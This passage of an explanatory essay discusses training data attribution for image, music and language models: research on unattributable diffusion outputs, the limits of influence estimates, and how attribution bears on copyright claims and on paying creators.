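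*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found influence functions fragile, unstable and inaccurate on larger networks. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, write that current methods are too unreliable for practical use. Their employer, Sony AI, belongs to a group that owns large music and film catalogues and would benefit from a method that worked. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that people acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. In a lawsuit, each side's expert could do this.

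### Images that no single artist explains

In *Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable* (*Nature Communications*, 2026), Dai and Gifford avoided these estimates by building image generators from separate parts. Each part trains on a different selection of pictures, and the generator averages the parts' predictions. To remove an artist, they switch off every part that trained on the artist's work. Each artist has a different combination of parts, so everyone else's work remains in at least one part that is still running. Twenty parts, with ten assigned to each picture, would provide enough combinations for 184,756 pictures.

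Dai and Gifford generated an image, then regenerated it from the same random noise with each picture, person or artist removed in turn from the training data. They called the largest resulting change the counterfactual radius. Across 24 generators, trained on between 256 and 162,770 images, the radius shrank as the training set grew.

An image from a generator trained on 1,336 artworks looked most like *Man in Prayer*, a 15th-century painting by Robert Campin or Rogier van der Weyden, and removing Campin's work changed the image considerably. Another generator, trained on 50,000 artworks, made an image that looked most like a landscape by Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work left that image almost unchanged, though a person comparing pictures by eye would probably have credited him.

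The evidence that an image does not depend on any one source at all is much weaker than the evidence that dependence shrinks. In a test with handwritten digits in pure black and white, only 14 of 3,731 images stayed identical whatever the researchers removed. In the rest of the study, "unattributable" means that the image changed little, and someone has to choose the threshold. Dai and Gifford also trained 1,282 ordinary generators to check that their design had not caused the effect, but each used at most 1,024 training images. They note that commercial generators trained on around a billion images still occasionally produce near-copies.

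They think this happens because large collections contain the same features many times, so a model can learn from other pictures what a missing one would have taught it. They therefore expect other kinds of model to behave similarly. MIT's *When AI art has no author* (2026) says it is still an open question whether language models do. Any such effect would have exceptions, since a model that recites pages of *1984* must have learned them from copies of *1984*.

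Dai and Gifford write that unattributability "ostensibly provides a refutation of access", which would let developers escape infringement by copying on a large enough scale. The objection from Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann applies here too. The developer copied the picture, and removing it from the training data may leave a similar output unchanged only because other copies remain. If the output resembles no protected work, it doesn't infringe, whether or not anyone can trace its sources. Grimmelmann told MIT that the paper gives reason to think attribution "will fail for interesting models", and that courts will need other ways to assess copying. Sag cites the study in his brief to Judge Stein.

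### Paying contributors

Some proposals would pay creators according to their influence on each output. *What's a Credit Worth?* (2026) proposes such payments for AI-generated music. It measures the influence of a musician's whole catalogue instead of each song, and advises platforms to compare several attribution methods before relying on one. A whole catalogue should give a stronger signal than a single song, but Dai and Gifford found that influence fades for whole artists too.

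The choice of formula matters as much as the accuracy of the measurement. Suppose five newspapers report that a bridge is closed, and a model needs only one report to answer correctly. Removing any one newspaper changes nothing, so a payment based on removal pays each newspaper nothing. A payment based on the Shapley value gives each a fifth of the fee. But if one newspaper republishes its report on a second site, and the system counts that site as another contributor, the owner gets two-sixths of the fee, which rewards duplication. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) argues that payments based on attribution create the wrong incentives.

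A developer could avoid the problem by paying into a common fund and dividing it by a fixed rule, such as an equal amount per book. Anthropic's per-book settlement came close to this, because nobody had to show that Claude's answers depended on any particular book.

### Proving harm

The choice of unit can also decide a claim for market dilution, because leaving out one novelist's thriller would barely change a model's output, while leaving out thousands of thrillers might change it a great deal. *GUDA*, a method for image generators, estimates the effect of removing a whole group of training images, such as those in one artistic style, by making a trained model unlearn the group. A similar estimate for books could help a class of authors, but it would measure only the effect on a model's output, and someone would still have to estimate the resulting lost sales.

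A near-zero result for one book doesn't excuse the original copying, because the developer copied the book whether or not any output depends on it. The result is more useful against a claim that a particular output came from that book, especially if the two share only a theme or style.

Dependence is easiest to prove for a work with no substitutes, such as the only newspaper report to explain why a bridge hummed. A model trained without that report couldn't give the cause. But if a model trained on it states the cause in new words, the answer takes only a fact from the report.
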